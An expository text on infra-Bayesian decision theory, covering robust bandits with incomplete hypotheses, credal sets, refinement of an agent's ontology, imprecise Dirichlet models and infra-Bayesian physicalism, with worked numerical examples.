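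In their class, the arms fill a ball, the outcomes fill another ball, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of affine constraints on the mean outcome y:

C y + B x + d = 0.

The matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown. In the disc, the constraint is y1 − x/2 = 0. For a given x, its solutions form a vertical line, and the possible mean outcomes are the points on that line inside the disc.

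The hypotheses also have to satisfy a condition called transversality, which keeps such lines from touching the edge of the disc at a single point or coming too close to doing so. Let D be the set of outcomes and K(x) the set of possible means for arm x. For some fixed S between 0 and 1, every point p that solves the equations but lies outside D must satisfy

distance(p, D) ≥ S × distance(p, K(x)).

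So a point on the line just outside the disc must be close to the part of the line inside the disc. In the example, the condition holds for any S up to √3/2, or about 0.87. If arm x fixed the mean of y1 at x instead of x/2, the line for x = 1 would touch the disc at one point, and no positive S would satisfy the condition.

Near-tangency makes small errors expensive. The table shows what happens when the learner's estimate of the mean of y1 is too low by 0.01.

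| True mean of y1 | True worst mean of y2 | Worst mean of y2 from the estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.866 | −0.872 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | −0.141 | −0.199 | 0.058 |
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.141 | 0.141 |

### The ellipsoid learner

Kosoy and Pathak combine an arm and an outcome into one vector, w = (1, x, y). In the disc game w has four coordinates, and the equation y1 − x/2 = 0 picks out a three-dimensional subspace of the vectors that fit the hypothesis. If there were no noise, the learner could record each new direction of this subspace as it appeared. Because outcomes are noisy, it keeps an ellipsoid centred on the origin instead and stretches it as evidence comes in. A first version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

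1. Start with a ball too small to contain any vector of the form (1, x, y).
2. For each arm x, treat y as a possible mean outcome if (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. If some arm has no possible means, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm with the best worst-case reward over its possible means.
3. Play that arm for n rounds and average the outcomes.
4. If the vector for this arm and average lies outside the ellipsoid, stretch the ellipsoid to include it. Then return to step 2.

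The method is optimistic because the learner overestimates the reward an arm guarantees when the ellipsoid leaves out some outcomes the adversary could choose. This usually happens, since apart from noise the ellipsoid contains only combinations of what the learner has seen. When the learner plays the arm that looks best, either the average reward is about as good as it expected, or the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid and gives it new information.

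Suppose the adversary in the disc game keeps the mean of y2 at zero, and the learner first tries arms 1 and −1. The averages are close to (1/2, 0) and (−1/2, 0). The ellipsoid then gives every arm x a possible mean near (x/2, 0), and the learner has no evidence that y2 can vary. The learner therefore expects about 0.5 per round from arm 1, although the true guarantee is only 0.067. This mistake loses the learner no reward, because arm 1 does yield 0.5 while the adversary keeps the mean of y2 at zero. If the adversary later moves the mean to (1/2, −0.866), the next average falls outside the ellipsoid, and the learner stretches the ellipsoid in that direction.

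The learner therefore never needs to learn directions that the adversary never uses. This explains how an agent can do well without identifying the true hypothesis. An adversary can exploit the learner's ignorance of a direction only by using that direction, which reveals it to the learner. The learner can lose up to a whole block of reward at each surprise, but each surprise also increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor. Because the volume cannot grow very large, the number of surprises grows only with the logarithm of n.

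Longer blocks increase the regret from each surprise but reduce the noise. The average over a block of n outcomes has an error of about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n to the regret over a game of T rounds. Surprises add about n, ignoring logarithms. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes both terms about T^(2/3), or 10,000 in a game of a million rounds.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

The first version wastes time when an arm turns out badly, because it finishes the block even if the early outcomes are far outside the ellipsoid. An improved version scores each arm by

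min over y in D of [r(x, y) + λ p(x, y)],

where p(x, y) measures how far the vector (1, x, y) extends relative to the ellipsoid, and λ is about √T. An outcome the learner has never seen can now lower an arm's score, but it carries a penalty for being unfamiliar.

The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome after every round. It ends the block once the number of rounds in it multiplied by p reaches 1. A very surprising average can end a block after a few rounds, while a slight discrepancy has to persist for much longer. The learner then stretches the ellipsoid, giving more weight to longer blocks because their averages are more accurate. It loses about λ per block, plus about 1/λ per round. With about log T blocks, the total loss is λ log T + T/λ, which is about √T apart from logarithms, or 1,000 for a million rounds.

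Choosing the arm is the hardest computation, because the learner has to maximize a score that is itself a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum, which turns the task into one quadratic problem with six constraints, regardless of the dimensions of the arms and outcomes. A known algorithm solves such problems approximately in polynomial time.

No learner can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors. Ordinary linear bandits are the special case in which the constraints fully determine the mean outcome, and every learner for them has worst-case regret of at least order √T. Allowing incomplete hypotheses therefore does not worsen the growth rate in this class.

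The bound has large constants. In the disc game, average regret per round can never exceed 1, but the explicit bound on it stays above 1 until T passes a trillion. The learner may do far better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments. Their proofs are very new. They say that AI models drafted the appendices from their notes over many revisions, and that GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T.

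### Small changes that make the problem hard

The learner's efficiency depends on the smooth shape of the balls and the simple form of the constraints. Kosoy and Pathak show that several modest changes make the problem NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. In the table, a simplex is a triangle or its equivalent in other dimensions.

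| Change to the game | Is there an efficient learner? |
|---|---|
| The arms form a simplex | Yes, by treating its corners as a finite set of arms |
| The arms form a general polytope, such as a cube | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |
| The outcomes form a simplex | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |
| The coefficients of y in the constraints depend on the arm | No, unless NP-hard problems are easy |

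The proof for the cube uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. An arm assigns each point a number from −1 to 1. For each line, the hypothesis sets one coordinate of the mean outcome in proportion to the difference between the numbers at the line's two ends. The reward is one further coordinate, which the hypothesis leaves free.

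As in the disc, moving the fixed coordinates away from the centre shrinks the range left for the free coordinate and improves its worst value. The best arm therefore makes the differences across the lines as large as possible. It can do this by giving every point either −1 or 1, which splits the points into the two groups of a maximum cut.

This problem is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, because finding the best arm is hard. One could use an efficient learner to find it by simulating the adversary, letting the learner play many rounds, and taking the arm from a randomly chosen round. If the learner's average regret is low, that arm is probably close to the best.

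Easy planning does not guarantee easy learning either. In another of their constructions, each hypothesis is a hidden group of k points in which every pair is guaranteed to be joined by a line. In each round, the learner picks k points and then sees a network. Its reward is the share of pairs among its points that the network joins. Someone who knows the hidden group can pick it and get the full reward. But the adversary can show the same network in every round, and a learner with low regret then has to find k points that are all joined to each other. This is the clique problem, which is NP-hard. The learner has all the relevant data after one round, so more observations do not help. In the earlier example of cliques and independent sets, by contrast, the hypotheses were hard to compute but easy to tell apart.

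### Inferring a credal set from several data sets

Robust bandits start with a supplied list of possible constraints. Credal learning theory, which Michele Caprio and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead constructs a credal set from the variation among several training sets, which may come from different distributions. For example, patient records from five hospitals might reflect five different populations. The theory then bounds how badly a predictor can do on new data from a distribution in the credal set.

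This gives the credal set an empirical basis, but the problem is easier because the predictor's choices do not affect the data it receives. It therefore does not need to explore, and no adversary reacts to it. Its guarantee also requires the next distribution to belong to the inferred set. If three slot machines pay 45, 50 and 55 per cent of the time, the smallest credal set containing their distributions excludes a fourth machine that pays 30 per cent. A robust bandit learner faces a similar risk when none of the constraints in its class is true.

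### What did the 2026 experiments test?

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent with a different design from the ellipsoid learner. It stores the corners of its set of weighted measures and offsets, which are enough to calculate every lower expectation. The update rule creates no new corners, so the calculations remain manageable in small problems. The agent handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes, a short list of hypotheses, and no state that persists between rounds.

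One experiment used the two arms whose reward probabilities can vary within [0.3, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8]. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, so it loses at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round compared with the better arm in the true environment. Each Bayesian agent was certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range. One that is certain the first arm is better can lose 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per round. This difference in worst-case loss comes entirely from the priors the researchers chose.

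The other experiment, with safe and risky worlds, included Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest expected reward and some that used Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. The table shows the 95th percentile of regret, which only one run in 20 exceeds.

| Agent | 99% of worlds risky, Bayesians expect 99% | 99% of worlds risky, Bayesians expect 1% | 1% of worlds risky, Bayesians expect 1% |
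|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 144 | 144 | 40 |
| Bayesian, highest expected reward | 144 | 960 | 4.8 |
| Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 124.8 | 950.4 | 6.8 |

These unlucky runs follow the same pattern as the median runs. (The small advantage of Thompson sampling in the first column is well within the margin of error.)

The experiment lacks an obvious baseline, a Bayesian who gives safe and risky worlds equal probability. The reported figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which the trapped arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. If so, that arm averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. In a safe world, it averages 0.4 more than the other arm. A Bayesian who knows which arm gives a reward more often should therefore avoid that arm whenever the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. With equal probabilities, the Bayesian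 would be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment tested priors of 1 and 99 per cent on a risky world, and only the 1 per cent prior leads to recklessness.

The comparison therefore favours the infra-Bayesian agent, which maximizes its worst-case reward and whose claimed advantage is in worst-case performance. Its criterion differs slightly from the experiments' score, which is regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. In the first experiment, an agent could lower its worst-case regret further, from 0.3 to 0.1875 per round on average, by pulling the second arm with probability 5/8 and the first with probability 3/8. This assumes that the rates could not depend on the result of each random choice.

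Aryal and colleagues also concede that their regret bounds remain linear, so the bound on the loss per round does not shrink as the game gets longer. However, if regret were measured against a law that allows both safe and risky worlds, the agent's cautious pulls in a safe world would add no regret, because the arm with the lower reward there has the better guarantee.

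## What happens to a hypothesis when the agent's ontology is refined?

The learners described so far use the same list of outcomes in every round. A clinic changes its list when it buys a better blood test, and so does a forecaster who has recorded days only as rainy or dry and now wants to note which dry days are sunny. Both have hypotheses stated in the old terms and want to use the new distinction without changing their other beliefs.

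### Splitting "dry" into cloudy and sunny

Suppose the forecaster's hypothesis is that the probability of rain tomorrow lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Let φ be the map that sends each fine state to the coarse state it came from, so that cloudy and sunny both go to dry, and rain goes to rain. A distribution q over the fine states has a coarse image φ(q), which gives each coarse state the total probability of its fine states. If C is the old credal set, the refined hypothesis is

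C* = { q : φ(q) is in C }.

C* contains every distribution over rain, cloudy and sunny that gives rain a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, however the remaining probability is split between cloudy and sunny. C* is also a credal set. It is nonempty because every coarse state contains at least one fine state, and it is closed and convex because adding up the probabilities of fine states is continuous and preserves weighted averages.

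When the sets of states are finite, refinement does not change the lower expectation of a quantity that depends only on the coarse state. The quantity has the same expected value under q as under φ(q), and every distribution in C is the image of some q in C*, so both minimums are taken over the same set of values. For example, a bet that pays $10 on a dry day has a lower expectation of $6 before and after the split.

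A quantity f that depends on the fine state takes its worst value within each coarse state:

min { E_q(f) : q in C* } = min { E_c(f_min) : c in C }, where f_min(k) = min { f(x) : φ(x) = k }.

No distribution in C* gives a lower expectation than this, because f is never below f_min. A distribution that puts all of each coarse state's probability on its worst fine state gives exactly this value. For example, an outing worth $10 in sunshine, $4 under cloud and nothing in rain counts as worth $4 on any dry day, so its lower expectation is 0.6 × $4 = $2.40. The same calculation gave the clinic's figure of 0.425 for each treatment after the cheap test.

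The probability of sunshine ranges from 0, if every dry day is cloudy, to 0.8, if rain has its lowest probability and every dry day is sunny. By contrast, an agent that treats all states as equally likely gives rain a probability of 1/2 when the states are rain and dry, and 1/3 when they are rain, cloudy and sunny, although it has learned nothing about rain. A careful Bayesian can avoid this by keeping rain at 1/2 and dividing the other half between cloudy and sunny. But the division is a guess, and a Bayesian who started with three states and the same knowledge might have given rain 1/3.

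The credal set avoids the guess, but the refined hypothesis contains no information about the new distinction. The forecaster will take $1 for certain over a bet that pays $10 if tomorrow is sunny, because the bet's lower expectation is zero. The bet would be at least as good in expectation even if just one dry day in six were sunny.

If this is the only hypothesis and it applies afresh each day, the forecaster cannot learn about sunshine from more observations. The hypothesis allows any division between cloud and sun on every day, so a thousand sunny days in a row would leave tomorrow's range unchanged. The forecaster needs further laws that constrain sunshine, such as one under which at least half of dry days are sunny. That law raises the lower probability of sunshine to 0.3.

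Refinement also gives the agent new policies, since it can now act differently after sunny and cloudy days. If a law gives a credal set for each day's weather, the agent can refine those sets one at a time. Its old policies keep their guarantees as long as its rewards still depend only on the coarse states. The new policies cannot guarantee more than the best old one, because the refined law allows every dry day to be cloudy, in which case distinguishing sunny from cloudy days gives the agent no extra information.

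### A bag of unknown colours

In 1996, Walley considered a bag of coloured marbles about which the agent knows nothing, not even which colours are possible. He proposed an invariance principle for such cases, under which inferences from observations should not depend on the set of outcomes used to represent them. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, uses Walley's example, in which six draws come out blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the problem is to find the probability that the next marble is red.

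A standard Bayesian answer starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the proportions of the colours. It works as if the agent had already seen some imaginary marbles before the first draw. If there are s imaginary marbles in total and α of them are red, then after n real draws with a reds the probability of red is

(a + α)/(n + s).

The number of imaginary marbles doesn't have to be whole. Adding one imaginary marble of each colour gives Laplace's rule when there are two colours, and Bernard lists several other proposals. All of them except Haldane's make the answer depend on how many colours the agent distinguishes.

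| Imaginary marbles | Red or other | Red, green or blue | Red, green, blue or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per colour (Bayes and Laplace) | 2/8 = 0.250 | 2/9 = 0.222 | 2/10 = 0.200 |
| Half per colour (Jeffreys) | 0.214 | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| One in total, shared equally (Perks) | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| None (Haldane) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Two in total, colours unknown (Walley) | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

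Haldane's method is invariant because it uses only the observed frequency, but that makes its predictions too extreme when there is little data. After a single red marble, it gives a probability of 1 that the next is red.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model fixes the total number of imaginary marbles and leaves their colours open. The probability of red is lowest when none of them is red and highest when all of them are, which gives the interval

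[a/(n + s), (a + s)/(n + s)].

With one red in six draws and s = 2, the interval for the probability of red is [1/8, 3/8]. The formula doesn't depend on the number of other colours, so the interval stays the same if the agent splits "other" into green and blue. The imaginary marbles that were "other" may now be green or blue, but all or none of the imaginary marbles could still be red.

The width of the interval also reflects how much the agent has seen. With two colours and s = 2, the interval starts at [0, 1] and shrinks to [100/202, 102/202], or about 0.495 to 0.505, after 100 marbles of each colour. Bernard points out that a Bayesian with a symmetric prior gives 1/2 both before and after these observations.

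Suppose the agent recorded the six draws only as "red" or "not red" and now begins to distinguish green from blue. The interval for red is still [1/8, 3/8], while the interval for green is [0, 7/8], because any or none of the other five marbles may have been green. Unlike the forecaster's refined hypothesis, this model assumes that the bag has fixed proportions and that each draw is a random sample from it, so the interval for green narrows as the agent records the colours of further draws. The same inference would not be justified for weather that does not satisfy similar assumptions.

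### Should the choice of categories never matter?

Statisticians still treat the invariance principle as a goal. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024), for example, proposes a different model that keeps the properties Walley considered important. The principle is most plausible when the categories are arbitrary labels, which the faces of a die are not. Someone who knows that a die has six similar faces has a reason to start with a probability near 1/6 for each, and to start lower if it had twenty.

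Categories can also be related. An agent that has drawn many light-blue marbles may reasonably expect some dark-blue ones, perhaps because the same factory makes both. Walley's model treats light blue and dark blue as no more alike than light blue and red, so light-blue draws count against dark blue just as red ones do.

Even for unrelated colours, the model ignores evidence that seems relevant. If six draws produce six different colours, the interval for a colour not yet seen is [0, 2/8]. The interval is the same if all six draws are blue, because in both cases the colour has not appeared in six draws. Most people would expect a new colour more strongly after the first sequence, because it suggests that the bag holds many colours.

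In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin developed an alternative in which the agent creates its categories as it observes them. They distinguish new categories that the agent can already describe, such as purple, from those it cannot. The distinction is useful because an agent can bet on purple before seeing it, but can bet on a category it cannot describe only as "something else".

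The model has a more serious weakness when the agent can misread colours. Suppose any colour has a small chance of being recorded as any other. Walley's set includes priors that make it almost certain that the whole bag is blue. If observations are perfect, one red marble refutes them. But if a blue marble might look red, then however many red observations the agent records, some prior in the set still makes it likely that they are all errors. The interval for red therefore stays at [0, 1]. Requiring every prior to give each colour a minimum share of the imaginary marbles would let the agent learn again, but the minimum would depend on the list of colours, so the model would lose its invariance.

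Someone also has to choose s, because invariance determines only how the estimate should treat categories, not how fast the agent should learn. With s = 1, the interval for red is [1/7, 2/7] instead of [1/8, 3/8]. At s = 0 the model becomes Haldane's, and in the limit as s goes to infinity the agent never learns anything.

### When the agent thinks of something new

Economists and philosophers study a similar problem, which they call growing awareness. An agent may notice a distinction within one of its states, as the forecaster did, or discover a possibility it had missed altogether, as when someone betting on red and black learns that a ball can be green. Bayes' rule doesn't cover either case, because it only redistributes probability over possibilities the agent already has.

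In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism, which they derived from postulates about choice. If P is the old distribution and P′ the new one, then for any old events A and B with positive probability,

P′(A)/P′(B) = P(A)/P(B).

Suppose red and black each had a probability of 1/2, and the agent now gives green 0.1. The rule reduces red and black to 0.45 each. If the agent later learns that the ball is not green, conditioning on that returns red and black to 1/2 each, which explains the name. When an old state splits, the old states still cover every possibility, so they keep their exact probabilities. Rain stays at 1/2, and the agent may divide the other half between cloudy and sunny as it likes.

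The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that becoming aware of something can give an agent good reason to change these ratios. In one of their examples, someone is wondering whether a local cinema will show a film in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to them that the difficulty of the language matters too. They think the owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy dialogue, which they associate with thrillers. They should now consider a thriller more likely than before.

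For example, suppose the person first gave thriller and comedy a probability of 1/2 each. They now think there is a 0.8 probability that the dialogue will be easy, and that the film is a thriller with probability 0.7 if the dialogue is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the ratio of the probability of thriller to that of comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.8, whereas reverse Bayesianism requires it to stay at 1.

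In another of their examples, someone sees their partner enter a friend's house on an evening when the partner claimed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Somebody else then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. The new explanation makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the friendship can now account for the secrecy.

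A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that the person in each story first becomes aware of a possibility and then reasons from something they already knew, such as the owner's character. The rule could apply to the first step and leave the second to ordinary reasoning. This saves the rule, but only as a description of a stage that may last no time at all. The rule then does not determine what the person should believe after thinking the matter through.

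The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a different difficulty. A guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and hears someone singing in the shower. The guest assigns probability 1/2 to "it is the landlord" and 1/2 to "it is Bob". As far as the guest knows, Bob is the only tenant, so "it is a tenant" also has probability 1/2. The guest then realises that another tenant may live there.

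Reverse Bayesianism applies to both descriptions, so the landlord must remain exactly as likely as Bob and exactly as likely as a tenant. Bob and a tenant must therefore be equally likely, so the other tenant has probability zero. To avoid this, the guest has to decide which old events should keep their probability ratios. The guest cannot determine this from the old probabilities, because "Bob" and "a tenant" were the same event in the old ontology.

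### Do credal sets avoid the counterexamples?

A refined credal set keeps all the old probabilities of coarse events, and therefore their ratios. If the cinema-goer's old credal set assigned thriller a probability of exactly 1/2, the refined one does too, and the film example counts against it just as it does against Karni and Vierø.

Credal sets help if the old probability of 1/2 reflected ignorance. A person with no information about the cinema's programme could have given "thriller" a probability range of, say, 0.3 to 0.7. The later figure of 0.64 lies within that range, so thinking about the dialogue narrows the old belief without contradicting it. The person still has to add what they know about the owner as a further constraint, because the refinement rule alone does not narrow the range.

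The affair is a harder case. The person confidently excluded an innocent friendship because they could think of no innocent reason for the visit. A credal set built from the same short list of explanations would probably exclude friendship too, and refining the set can't restore it. The agent has to revise the old hypothesis, which requires remembering the reasoning behind it.

The new probabilities of Mahtani's guest depend on the choice of map. If φ sends both Bob and the other tenant to the old state "a tenant", the landlord keeps a probability of 1/2 and Bob's ranges from 0 to 1/2. If "Bob" is the old state and the other tenant is a wholly new possibility, Bob and the landlord stay equally likely and both lose probability. A cautious guest could adopt a credal set large enough to include both results. But the formula for C* requires a specified map, and an agent that has just changed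 its concepts may not know which map is right.

The formula also doesn't cover a wholly new possibility, because φ has no coarse state to map it to. The agent could use the set of all distributions that give a member of C when conditioned on the old states. If the new possibility may have any probability up to 1, every bet that pays nothing on it has a lower expectation of zero. An agent that had included a state for "something else" from the start could treat the discovery as a refinement of that state, but it would still have had to decide how much probability to allow that state.

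### Merging states and keeping the guarantee

An agent may also want fewer states. A Markov decision process is a world in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Many realistic processes have too many states to learn or even list. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* shows how to merge states into broader ones and replace the transition probabilities with credal sets.

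Its example is a population of Sumatran tigers that a conservation group can either protect from poachers or leave alone. If the group does nothing, the yearly probability of extinction depends on how well the tigers' habitats are connected. The probability is 0.2 at 25 per cent connectivity and 0.08 at 50 per cent. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes over time, so the group uses only two states, extant and extinct. Doing nothing then has a credal set in which the probability of extinction lies between 0.08 and 0.2.

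In general, let T(x, a) be the distribution over next states after action a in the fine state x. For a coarse state k, the merged process uses

T̄(k, a) = the smallest credal set containing φ(T(x, a)) for every x with φ(x) = k.

If rewards depend only on the coarse state and the action, any policy for the merged process earns at least as much in the full process as it is guaranteed to earn in the merged one. The agent may not know which fine state it is in at each step, but given the history, the true distribution over the next coarse state is a weighted average of the distributions φ(T(x, a)). A convex set that contains these distributions also contains all their weighted averages.

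A single average transition probability would not give this protection. If the group assumed a yearly extinction probability of 0.14, it would expect the population to survive ten years with probability 0.86^10, or 22 per cent. In a landscape that stays fragmented, the probability is actually 0.8^10, or 11 per cent. The merged process guarantees a survival probability of only 11 per cent. It also allows connectivity to depend on the entire past, so the group does not need to model how habitats recover.

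The group can find its best policy by working backwards. For each state in the last year, it picks the action with the best worst case over the credal set. That worst case is the state's value, and the group uses these values to choose its actions in the year before. Suppose tigers alive at the end of the year are worth 10, and protecting them subtracts 1 from that value and reduces the probability of extinction to 0.05. Protection is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. Doing nothing is worth 8.0 at worst and 9.2 at best, so the group protects the tigers.

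A group that could measure connectivity would do nothing in a year when connectivity was 50 per cent, and would gain 0.7. The guarantee therefore still holds after merging, but the group misses chances to do better. Merging can also make the guarantee lower than it needs to be. If a fragmented year were always followed by a well-connected one, the lowest probability of surviving two years without protection would be 0.8 × 0.92, or 74 per cent. The merged process cannot represent that rule, so it guarantees only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent.

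The merged process is most useful when the merged states behave similarly, because the credal sets are then narrow. When the full process has finitely many states, working backwards is also efficient, because the minimum over each credal set occurs at a corner and each corner comes from one of the merged states. For infinite games with discounted rewards, Appel and Kosoy proved that an agent with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

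When an agent has to learn the credal sets, merging 100 states into 10 reduces Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for episodes by a factor of about 32. The benchmark is also lower, because regret is now measured only against the best guarantee in the merged process. An efficient algorithm is known for the older, weaker regret bound, but whether any efficient algorithm can achieve the newer one is an open problem.

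Merging cannot produce every law if the coarse state must always be visible to the agent. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* proves, however, that any law has an equivalent process with hidden states. The proof treats an entire environment and the history so far as a single state, so it does not make the law easier to compute with.

### Small changes in a hypothesis

An agent with a rich ontology would probably build its hypotheses from smaller statements instead of listing credal sets one by one. Infra-Bayesian logic is an attempt to provide a language for this. "And" corresponds to the intersection of two sets, "or" to the smallest credal set that contains both, and maps such as φ carry statements from one set of states to another. Some of these operations are not continuous, so a small error in a statement can cause a large error in the resulting hypothesis.

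Refinement is continuous when the sets of states are finite, but it can be discontinuous when they are infinite. Suppose the fine state is the true temperature, from 0 to 60 degrees, and the coarse state is the reading on a thermometer that stops at 50. A crop is worth $100 up to 50 degrees and loses $10 with each further degree. If the hypothesis is that the thermometer will show a particular reading below 50, however close to 50, the true temperature equals the reading and the crop is worth $100. If the hypothesis is that the reading will be exactly 50, the true temperature could be anything from 50 to 60, so the lower expectation of the crop's value drops to $0.

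"And" can fail even with three states, such as rain, sunshine and cloud. Suppose one statement is that the probability of rain is 0.3, and another is that the probability of rain plus 0.001 times the probability of sunshine is 0.3. Together they imply that sunshine has probability zero, so cloud has probability 0.7 and a bet that pays $10 if it is cloudy is worth $7. If the 0.001 is replaced by zero, the two statements are the same, the probability of sunshine can be anything from 0 to 0.7, and the bet's lower expectation is $0.

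In both examples the set suddenly grows at the limit, so the guarantee falls. A guarantee that an agent proves for ever closer approximations may therefore fail for the exact hypothesis. Giving each statement about rain a margin of error removes the jump in the second example, because the two sets then overlap in more than a thin slice. Kosoy and Pathak's transversality condition rules out a similar problem in their bandits.

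### Does the order of the parts matter?

A second difficulty arises when a hypothesis combines ordinary chance with Knightian uncertainty. In a game with a fair coin and a switch in an unknown position, the player wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails if the switch is off, and nothing happens if it is on. If the switch is set before the toss, the player's expected winnings are zero in either position. But if someone can set it after seeing the coin, they can turn it off only for tails, and the lower expectation falls to −$5.

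*Compositional Imprecise Probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2025) shows that, under the usual mathematics for combining credal sets, this difference depends on the order in which a program lists its parts. If the switch comes first, it has one position for both results of the coin, but if the coin comes first, the switch can have a different position for each result. The order of two independent draws makes no difference for ordinary probabilities, so a modeller could easily reorder the parts and change the hypothesis by accident.

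They solve this by naming each Knightian choice. If both branches use switch 1, they share one unknown position. If one uses switch 1 and the other uses switch 2, the positions can differ. The order of independent parts then no longer matters, and the resulting bounds are never looser than the usual method's and are sometimes tighter. An agent that splits "dry" in its hypotheses about several towns must likewise choose whether the unknown share of sunshine is common to all the towns or separate for each.

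Even when the unknowns are named, the computation can be large. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, built a programming language on this idea and tested it on versions of Ellsberg's urn with more and more colours. One colour has a known share, an urn with three colours has one named unknown, and each additional colour adds another. An urn with 15 colours therefore has 13 unknowns, and the exact method checks all 8,192 combinations of their two extreme settings.

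They also tried a faster method that calculates with intervals in a single pass. Its bounds always contain the true ones, but it does not record which unknowns are the same. In a program with the same payoffs as the switch game, it gives an expected value between −5 and 5, although the two branches share one unknown and the exact answer is 0.

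## Can beliefs and goals be stated so that they survive a change of ontology?

A forecaster who wants dry days can keep that goal after splitting "dry" into cloudy and sunny, because the map φ shows which new states count as dry. A new scientific theory may not come with such a map. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and then learns that quantum fields describe the world better than everyday objects do. No variable in the new theory stands for a paperclip, so the goal doesn't assign a value to any of the new states. Peter de Blanc named this problem an ontological crisis in 2011.

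Beliefs have a similar problem. The learners described so far state their hypotheses in terms of their own actions and observations, but the laws of physics do not refer to what any particular agent will see.

### Locating the agent in the world

An agent that believes in certain laws of physics needs a bridge rule to predict what its camera will show. This rule translates physical states into observations, and the agent's actions into physical changes. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) suspect that such a rule takes longer to describe than the laws themselves, which would be a problem for an agent whose prior favours simple hypotheses.

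One reply is that the extra length hinders learning only slightly. Solomonoff induction, the idealized predictor that favours short programs, makes only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes before it predicts as well as a thousand-bit rule. Kosoy and Appel answer that the extra length may hinder practical learners far more. For example, if an agent guessing a password gets no feedback until it succeeds, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the password's length.

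Bridge rules also distort what counts as simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, so that every pixel goes black. If an agent states its hypotheses in terms of pixels, it can cheaply add a clause under which a constant of physics changes whenever all the pixels are black. To a physicist this clause is absurdly complicated, because it has to single out one camera from all the matter in the universe. Such an agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it cannot count the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution. (Bridge rules also make some simulation hypotheses look simpler than they should.)

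An agent could try to avoid an ontological crisis by attaching to each physical theory a map from the theory's states to paperclips. But this map is another bridge rule and has the same faults. Once a theory includes the map, adding a clause that doubles a physical constant when all paperclips are red makes the theory only slightly longer.

### Hypotheses about programs

Kosoy and Appel's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, states goals in terms of computations. It starts with a finite list of programs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent cannot run everything, so it does not know which. (Programs that never halt get an output too. This does no harm, because nothing the agent sees could contradict it.)

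A hypothesis has two parts. The first is a set of physical states, which may describe tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, and can differ between hypotheses. The second is a joint credal set over computational universes and those physical states. It has to be joint because physical events can depend on program outputs. For instance, if someone runs a program on a working computer, the number on the screen has to match the program's output.

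An operation called the bridge transform takes this joint credal set and derives which programs the physical world runs. Informally, the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the product of 7 and 9. The world does not compute this product if nobody ever works it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, because then nothing physical depends on the answer.

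This also lets the agent locate itself in the world. An agent's source code takes a history as input and outputs an action. In Filan's second AXRP interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers two possible outputs of its own program on the input "red room", raising the left hand and raising the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the world runs the agent's program on that input, so the agent exists and sees a red room. The agent therefore needs no separate bridge rule.

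### One program with a one-bit output

The smallest example has a single program, which outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on. The hypothesis places no constraint on the output, but it sets the probability that the lamp is on to 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.9 if it is 1.

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair of output and lamp state, namely the set of outputs that the physical world leaves open. If this open set is {0, 1}, the world does not run the program. If it contains only the true output, the world does run it. A distribution over these triples belongs to the transformed hypothesis if it passes two tests:

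1. The true output always belongs to the open set.
2. Take any rule for changing the output, such as "make it 0". Apply it to every triple, and delete those whose new output is outside their open set. The weights left on each pair of output and lamp state must not exceed those of some distribution in the original hypothesis.

The second test captures the idea that if the physical world does not depend on the output, we can change the output without changing anything physical.

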